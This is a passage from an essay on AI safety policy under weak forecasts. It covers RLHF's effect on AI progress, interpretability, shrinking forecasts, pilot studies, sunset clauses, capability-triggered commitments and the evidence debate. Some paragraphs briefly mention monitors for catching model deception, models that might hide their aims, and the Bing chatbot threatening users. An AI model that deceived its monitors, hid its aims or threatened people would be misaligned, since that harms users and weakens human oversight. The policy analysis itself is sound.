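Paul Christiano responded in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), arguing that researchers needed to try this simple method before they could make much progress on harder problems, such as supervising AI on tasks that people can't judge. He thought RLHF had little effect on the speed of AI development, because companies could have made similar products by training models to imitate good answers, and would have adopted RLHF anyway once it became valuable enough. He also expected that slower progress at first would have led to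 faster and more abrupt progress later.

Oliver Habryka objected in the comments on the post that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which had attracted far less attention. Christiano replied that it mattered more that OpenAI had made the model easy for anyone to talk to.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that RLHF lowered the eventual chance of an AI catastrophe by 1 percentage point, but that each year it brought powerful AI forward raised that chance by 0.5 points because people had less time to prepare. If RLHF brought powerful AI forward by three months, it lowered the risk by about 0.9 points overall. If it brought powerful AI forward by three years, it raised the risk by 0.5 points. People who agree about how well RLHF works could therefore disagree about whether funding it was a mistake, because they have different estimates of how much it sped up AI.

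In 2017 a forecaster had only results from simulated robots and simple video games to go on. Better evidence came in 2020, when *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al.) found that people preferred summaries from a model trained with RLHF to those from a conventionally trained model ten times as large. From then on, a forecaster could have predicted that RLHF would make AI products more attractive and so have commercial effects as well as any effects on safety. The size of the public's response to ChatGPT was much harder to foresee. Even with hindsight, it is a matter of judgement how soon other companies would have developed RLHF on their own.

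### Interpretability

*Interpretability* research tries to explain how a neural network works by studying what happens inside it. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed breaking networks down into features, such as a detector for curves in an image, and the circuits that connect them. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic hoped that this research would eventually allow something like a code review of an AI model, which could find dangers or give strong guarantees of safety. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei set a goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027.

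In December 2026, Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* announced that Anthropic's team would put less emphasis on explaining networks completely and more on safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. Complete explanation had proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text was going better. Anthropic was already using such tools in its monitoring, though the team did not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

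The early aims can't be scored as forecasts, because nobody attached probabilities to them. Amodei's goal has a date, but people could disagree about what counts as "most" problems or as reliable detection. To learn from the outcome, a funder would have needed a narrower question, such as whether an interpretability tool would detect a certain kind of deception better than a monitor that reads only the model's written output.

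Warnings came before the change of priorities. Anthropic's *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024) reported that researchers had found millions of features in one of its models, but that finding all of them with the same method would take far more computing power than training the model had. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tested features of this kind as a way to detect harmful requests. They reported in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025) that a simpler, older technique worked better, and they moved away from the approach. By mid-2025, a forecaster had good reason to doubt that a complete explanation was close.

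Predicting what would work instead would have been harder. *Zoom In* studied networks that recognize images, so a forecaster reading it in 2020 had little reason to ask about translating a language model's internal activity into text. Someone who rejected the whole field because its most ambitious aim looked out of reach would have missed the tools Anthropic now uses.

How much an interpretability tool reduces risk depends on what other monitors would catch without it. Suppose the tool detects 60% of a model's serious misbehaviour and a monitor that reads the model's written output detects 50%, with 45% detected by both. Adding the tool then raises the share detected by 15 percentage points, from 50% to 65%.

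## Choosing measures and research agendas when forecasts are weak

A weak forecast can still improve a decision if people shrink it before comparing it with others. For example, a funder might be choosing between two measures that cost the same. Measure A is a new kind of law, and its forecast is an advocate's rough estimate. Measure B is a modest change in procedure that researchers have already tried. Before seeing either forecast, the funder expects the effects of measures to average zero and vary around zero by about 0.1 SD, a prior variance of 0.01.

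| Measure | Forecast effect (SD) | Variance of the noise | Weight on the forecast | Estimate after shrinkage (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.04 | 20% | 0.06 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.0025 | 80% | 0.08 |

Webb's formula, V/(V + N), gives a weight of 0.01/0.05 = 0.2 for A and 0.01/0.0125 = 0.8 for B. A's forecast is three times as large as B's, but B is the better choice because its weight is four times as large. A still has a 42% chance of having the larger effect, but it also has a 25% chance of doing harm, compared with 4% for B.

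Choosing the option with the highest raw forecast tends to disappoint, even when every forecast is unbiased, because the highest forecast is often highest by luck. *Optimizer's curse* quotes an example from Smith and Winkler, who introduced the idea in 2006. If three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard error of 1, the highest estimate will average 0.85. With ten such options it would average 1.54, so a funder who reads many proposals should be more suspicious of the top-rated one than a funder who reads few.

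*Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments* (2019) tested whether shrinkage leads to better choices in experiments that keep moving participants toward the options that seem to work. Shrinking the estimates raised the chance of giving people the best option by up to 30% to 40% in two of the experiments and did not lower it in any experiment.

But the ranking of A and B depends on the prior. A ranks higher if effects typically differ by more than about 0.13 SD. With the variance of 0.054 that Bernard measured in long-run trials, the estimated effect is 0.17 SD for A and 0.10 for B. A also ranks higher if the funder expects an average effect of 0.06 SD, as in large education trials, instead of zero. The estimates are then 0.11 for A and 0.09 for B, because the noisier forecast moves further toward the base rate. The funder should therefore write down a prior before seeing the forecasts, since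 it is otherwise easy to pick one that favours the measure they already like.

Some analysts estimate the prior from the options themselves, by shrinking each result toward the average of all of them. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that this works best with many similar options. With only a few, analysts can't reliably estimate how much the true effects differ, and the method can undervalue an option that is far better than the rest. If one programme has an effect of 0.5 SD and four others have none, giving each programme's own result 80% of the weight reduces the estimate for the good one to 0.42. It still ranks first, but a funder might wrongly conclude that it isn't worth its cost. A legislature comparing four AI bills would have too few options for this method and would need another source for its prior.

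### Paying to find out first

If the funder could learn the true effects of A and B before choosing, the expected effect of the choice would rise from 0.08 to about 0.11 SD. Information that can change a choice is worth paying for, up to a limit the funder can calculate.

A hypothetical research agenda costs 10 units and has a 20% chance of producing a benefit of 40 units. Funding it outright loses 2 units on average, since 20% of 40 is 8. A pilot study costs 1 unit and gives a positive result for 80% of the agendas that would succeed and 20% of those that would fail.

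Out of 100 such agendas, 20 would succeed and 80 would fail. The pilots come out positive for 16 of the 20 and 16 of the 80, so half of the 32 positive results are correct. Funding those 32 costs 320 and yields 16 × 40, or 640. After subtracting 100 for the pilots, the funder gains 220, or 2.2 per agenda. The pilots miss four agendas that would have succeeded, but funding all 68 with negative results to get those four would cost 680 and yield 160.

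A pilot this accurate is worth running if it costs less than 3.2. A less accurate one may be worth less than 1. For example, a pilot that judged only 60% of the successes and 60% of the failures correctly would be worth 0.4.

The funder also has to be willing to stop if the pilot's results are negative. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models companies' decisions about adopting AI, makes the general point that a pilot has value only through its effect on the later decision. A funder who would pay for the agenda whatever the pilot found loses 3 on average, which is the earlier loss of 2 plus the 1 spent on the pilot. Even a funder who pays for the agenda after only half of the negative results loses 0.4 on average. Grantmakers who have hired a team and announced a programme may find it hard to stop more often than that.

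Waiting for the pilot can also make the research less useful. The 32 funded agendas have to yield at least 420 to cover their own cost and the pilots', so the gain disappears if the delay destroys more than about 34% of the benefit. The pilot can take four years if the results lose 10% of their value each year, but only about seven months if they lose half.

Research on AI can easily exceed that limit. Anthropic (2026) supported a long laboratory trial to learn whether its models help people with dangerous biology, and found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

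When delay would lose that much of the benefit, a funder can start the agenda and the pilot together and stop the agenda if the pilot's result is negative. If the agenda has spent 3 of its 10 units by then, the expected gain is only 0.16, but that is better than waiting if waiting would destroy a third of the benefit. This approach works only if the early spending is small, so it suits a project that begins with a few researchers better than one that begins by building a laboratory.

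### Laws that can be corrected

A legislature can make a law easier to correct by limiting how long it lasts or by requiring a review. If a rule is equally likely to be good or harmful, and does one unit of good or harm each year accordingly, keeping it for all ten years has an expected value of zero. If legislators review it after two years and repeal it if it is harmful, it produces either 10 units of good or 2 of harm, for an expected value of 4.

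That figure assumes a perfect review. If the review is right 80% of the time, the average gain is 2.4, and if it is no better than a coin toss, the gain is zero. A review clause is therefore worth little for a law whose effects nobody can measure within two years, unless the legislature also pays for data that would make them easier to measure.

A *sunset clause* ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, while a *review clause* leaves the law in place unless the legislature acts. Legislatures often fail to act, in which case a sunset clause ends even good laws and a review clause keeps even bad ones. Both clauses also have drawbacks while the law is in force. A developer may put off hiring testers for a law that could lapse in two years, and the law's opponents get a second chance to defeat it.

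Changing a law later does not undo what happened in the meantime. Once thousands of people have copied a model's weights, nobody can recall them. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) points out that anyone who has the weights may be able to remove the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. If legislators are unsure whether publication is safe, a temporary ban keeps both options open, because they can lift it later. However, outside researchers and small companies cannot use the model while the ban lasts.

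### Triggers tied to capabilities

An *if-then commitment* is a promise to have certain safeguards in place if an AI model reaches a certain capability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. In the Carnegie Endowment's main example, the capability is advising someone well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction. A developer could then release the model only if determined users reliably failed to get such advice from it. The developer would also have to protect the model's weights from theft by terrorists.

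People who disagree about the pace of AI can agree on a rule that requires safeguards once tests find a specified capability. Those who expect the capability next year expect the safeguards to start then, while those who think it will never arrive expect to pay for little more than the tests. The rule applies whenever the capability arrives, whereas a fixed starting date could prove too early or too late.

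Triggers still depend on short-range forecasts, because safeguards take time to prepare. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind's framework uses early-warning tests with an alert threshold that should show when a model may reach a dangerous capability level before the next round of testing.

A developer that needs six months to prepare safeguards and tests its models every three months needs an alert nine months before the models reach a dangerous level of some skill. If their score on that skill doubles every six months, the alert threshold has to be 35% of the dangerous level. But if the score starts doubling every three months, the models will reach the dangerous level only four and a half months after passing the threshold. The developer may not detect this until its next test, up to three months later, so the safeguards could arrive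 four and a half months late. A lower threshold would leave more time, but the developer would have to pay for safeguards before its models needed them.

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and its experience shows that triggers can work but can also fail. The policy led the company to develop better filters for dangerous questions about chemistry and biology, and the company switched on its stricter set of safeguards in May 2025. Other companies adopted similar policies.

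But the thresholds were much harder to apply than Anthropic had expected. Its models eventually passed most of the quick tests on biology, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Passing didn't show that the risk was high either, because answering questions about biology is easier than guiding someone through making a weapon. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway when it was unsure, but found that its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking other companies and governments to act. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further tests would show a model had crossed a threshold.

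A trigger that demands a lot of a company also gives it a reason not to admit that it has reached the trigger. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, list this among the reasons for the policy's overhaul in February 2026, which dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, less careful competitors would take the lead. Williams and Freund had already doubted that the company would pause, partly because the old policy had an escape clause for that situation. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep, but worry that other developers will now weaken their own commitments.

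A legal trigger that applied to every leading developer would reduce the problem of competition, and outside testers would have less reason than developers to overlook a crossed threshold. Neither measure would make an ambiguous test result clear. Legislators could address this by requiring the safeguards unless a developer can show that its model is below the threshold. Developers would then have to apply the safeguards whenever results were ambiguous, including to some harmless models.

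People may also grow used to capabilities that once alarmed them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that AI has already done, or nearly done, things that people in 2020 would have named as reasons to stop, such as behaving deceptively. It concludes that companies should now pause as if they had promised to. But nobody made those promises, and it is easy in hindsight to choose triggers for a pause that AI has already passed. The post therefore supports writing triggers down early more strongly than it supports the particular triggers it proposes.

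Even a clear and honest capability test can miss a growing danger. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) explains that pre-release tests have limited power to predict harm, because harm also depends on how many people use a model, what they connect it to and how well society can cope. A model that is harmless as a chatbot could do serious damage once a power company lets it operate equipment, even with the same test scores. A rule could also cover such uses, for example by requiring a review before a model takes control of equipment.

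### Spreading money over several agendas

Funders who can't tell which research will succeed can support several agendas at once. If five agendas each have a 20% chance of success and don't depend on each other, there is a 67% chance that at least one succeeds.

The chance that at least one agenda succeeds is lower if the agendas share an assumption. Suppose all five can work only if researchers can read a model's intentions from its internal activity. If there is a 40% chance that this is possible, and each agenda then has a 50% chance of success, each still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 39%. A funder who assessed the proposals one at a time would not notice this drop. Asking each applicant what would make the whole approach fail would help reveal the shared assumption.

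Spreading money across several agendas does not help if each is expected to lose. Fully funding five agendas like the one in the pilot example, without pilots, would lose 10 units on average, while running a pilot for each would gain 11. Spreading money can also leave every agenda with too little to reach a result, especially when the work needs a lot of computing power.

### How much evidence a government should wait for

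None of these methods settles how much evidence a government should have before it restricts AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Early rules may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting could "leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible" (quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, 2025).

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies. Supporters of evidence-based AI policy want regulators to focus on *marginal risk*, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with tools such as search engines. They can cite the laboratory trial in which AI gave novices no measurable help, although forecasters had expected a large benefit.

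Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object that the available evidence is biased toward doing nothing. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Lawyers also advise companies against writing down dangers, because opponents could use the documents in court. And there is no direct evidence of an unprecedented disaster until it happens. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew successfully nine times before it was destroyed during its tenth launch.

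Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which delayed regulation by stressing scientific doubt. This comparison is less convincing than their point about disclosure, because they chose cases in which the danger proved real. Such cases can't show how often a demand for evidence has prevented a bad law.

Casper and colleagues separate two kinds of rules. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do with AI, and a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone them. *Process* rules govern how developers work, such as by requiring them to register models, report incidents or hire independent assessors. Casper and colleagues argue that a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules produce evidence. They list 15 measures of this kind. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions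 they examined fully required independent risk assessments, though China, the European Union and South Korea partly did.

Supporters of evidence-based policy can reply that they already recommend much of this, including testing before release, more public disclosure, monitoring of harms after release and legal protection for outside researchers. They reserve their high standard of evidence for policies that are hard to undo or impose large costs, so the two camps are closer on a law on outside testing than on a law that blocks releases.

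Developers might still object that 15 sets of paperwork are a burden, or that process rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that the leading developers have already promised to do the most demanding parts, such as risk assessments. They add that if stricter rules follow, it will be because the information persuaded policymakers. That second answer is strong, but it also implies that any process rule, like a pilot study, has to be able to change what someone does. The Massachusetts amendment would not delay a release, so its evaluations would have to change behavior through publicity, customers, courts or later laws.

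For rules that do block a release, the amount of evidence needed depends on how much harm would come from wrongly adopting or wrongly rejecting them. If a rule has drawbacks worth 2 units and would prevent half of a 100-unit harm, it is worth adopting whenever the chance of that harm is above 4%. Waiting for near certainty would mean rejecting it even at 50%. But using this test requires an estimate of that chance. Forecasts of serious AI risks fall on both sides of 4%, and the forecasters with the best short-run records also disagree.

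The *International AI Safety Report* warns that if AI progresses extremely quickly and models often hide their aims, waiting until a loss of control is clearly likely may leave too little time to prepare. It adds that preparation has costs and that the risk may never occur. Casper and colleagues have the stronger argument when it comes to preparations that take years and cost little, such as training government evaluators. Expensive restrictions on particular products need more evidence, unless the harm they would prevent is irreversible.

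In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put more weight on *resilience*, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that aligning models and limiting access to them will be enough.

Resilience is useful when forecasts are weak because many defences work whatever the source of the threat. Fixing flaws in hospital software protects patients from human criminals as well as AI agents, so the money isn't wasted if a forecast of AI attacks turns out to be wrong. A government can also strengthen such defences without first working out when AI will reach a particular capability.

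Preparing for recovery doesn't help against a harm that leaves nobody to recover. It also gets harder as organizations come to depend on AI. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that American operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. If a water company's staff forget how to run the plant without AI, a backup plan that relies on them will fail. Kapoor and colleagues can answer that they want a broad set of defences, including alignment, and that they accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time. But dividing money among those defences still requires at least a rough forecast of what each would achieve.

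### A record for an outside-testing law

People who adopt a measure can write down beforehand what they expect it to do and what result would make them abandon it. The record below uses invented numbers for a law like the Massachusetts amendment that applies to five developers, with an outside evaluation every 120 days.

| Entry | Outside-testing law |
|---|---|
| Claimed effect | After two years, covered developers fix 10 percentage points more of their serious flaws before release than they would have without the law (80% range: 0 to 20 points) |
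| Comparison | The change at covered developers since the year before the law, minus the change at developers outside it |
| Indicator at 6 months | All five developers have had their evaluations on time |
| Indicator at 12 months | Evaluators find at least 70% of the flaws that officials have deliberately planted in test models |
| Indicators at 24 months | The number of serious flaws that evaluators found and developers had missed, and the share of all serious flaws fixed before release |
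| Benchmarks | No effect, and a continuation of the covered developers' earlier trend |
| Result that would end the law | Evaluators find the planted flaws but no serious flaw that developers had missed in 30 evaluations, and the estimated gain in fixes is below 3 points |

The claimed effect has already been reduced from the sponsor's first estimate. A sponsor who first expected 20 points might halve that, as Vivalt recommends for forecasts of social programmes. The claimed effect is also a forecast of the difference the law makes, not a conditional forecast of what will happen if the law passes.

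Five developers, each with about three evaluations a year, would have about 30 evaluations in two years. If each evaluation had a one-in-ten chance of finding a missed flaw, the chance of finding none in all 30 would be about 4%. The true figure is somewhat higher, because successive models from one developer resemble each other and the same evaluator may overlook the same flaw repeatedly. Finding no missed flaws in 30 evaluations would still be far more informative than two years without a catastrophe.

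Evaluators could also find nothing because they are poor at their work, which the planted flaws are there to check. If evaluators miss most of them, the legislature should improve the testing before judging the law. Developers might also have become more careful because they knew outsiders would be looking, and then an absence of new findings would be a success. That is why the law ends only if the share of flaws fixed has barely risen as well. The estimate of that rise is the weakest part of the record, because the law covers only five developers and others may copy them. The true gain could easily be 8 points when the estimate is 2, so officials should publish the range of uncertainty with the estimate.

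Someone other than the law's sponsor should score the record, on a date written into the law, to avoid the self-scoring and missed deadlines that Prieto found at Open Philanthropy. The legislature would also have to choose whether the law stays in force or expires if it never discusses the scores. For this law, a review clause is probably safer than a sunset clause, because keeping a useless testing law for a few more years wastes some money and staff time, while letting a useful one expire could allow a dangerous flaw to reach the public.
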